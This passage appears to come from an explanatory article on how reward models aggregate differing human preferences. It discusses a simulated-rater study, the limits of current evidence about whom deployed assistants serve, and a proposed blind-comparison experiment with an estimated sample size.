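Simulations are useful because researchers know the right answer. Gopinadh and colleagues programmed 60 simulated raters to follow a preferred style 80% to 85% of the time, so they could check whether a reward model recovered each group's preference. Such a test can expose a faulty method, but it can't show how often real users split into three equal groups with conflicting tastes, because the researchers chose that split themselves.

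None of these studies directly measures whom a deployed assistant serves. The four-domain calculations use real choices but no trained model. The experiments with trained models use systems far smaller than today's leading assistants and score their outputs with a predictor, a panel's stated values or another language model. For a more direct test, researchers could train one model per target on the same people's comparisons, then ask new members of each group to compare the models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. They would need about 2,200 independent comparisons from each group for each pair of models to detect a 53% win rate reliably.
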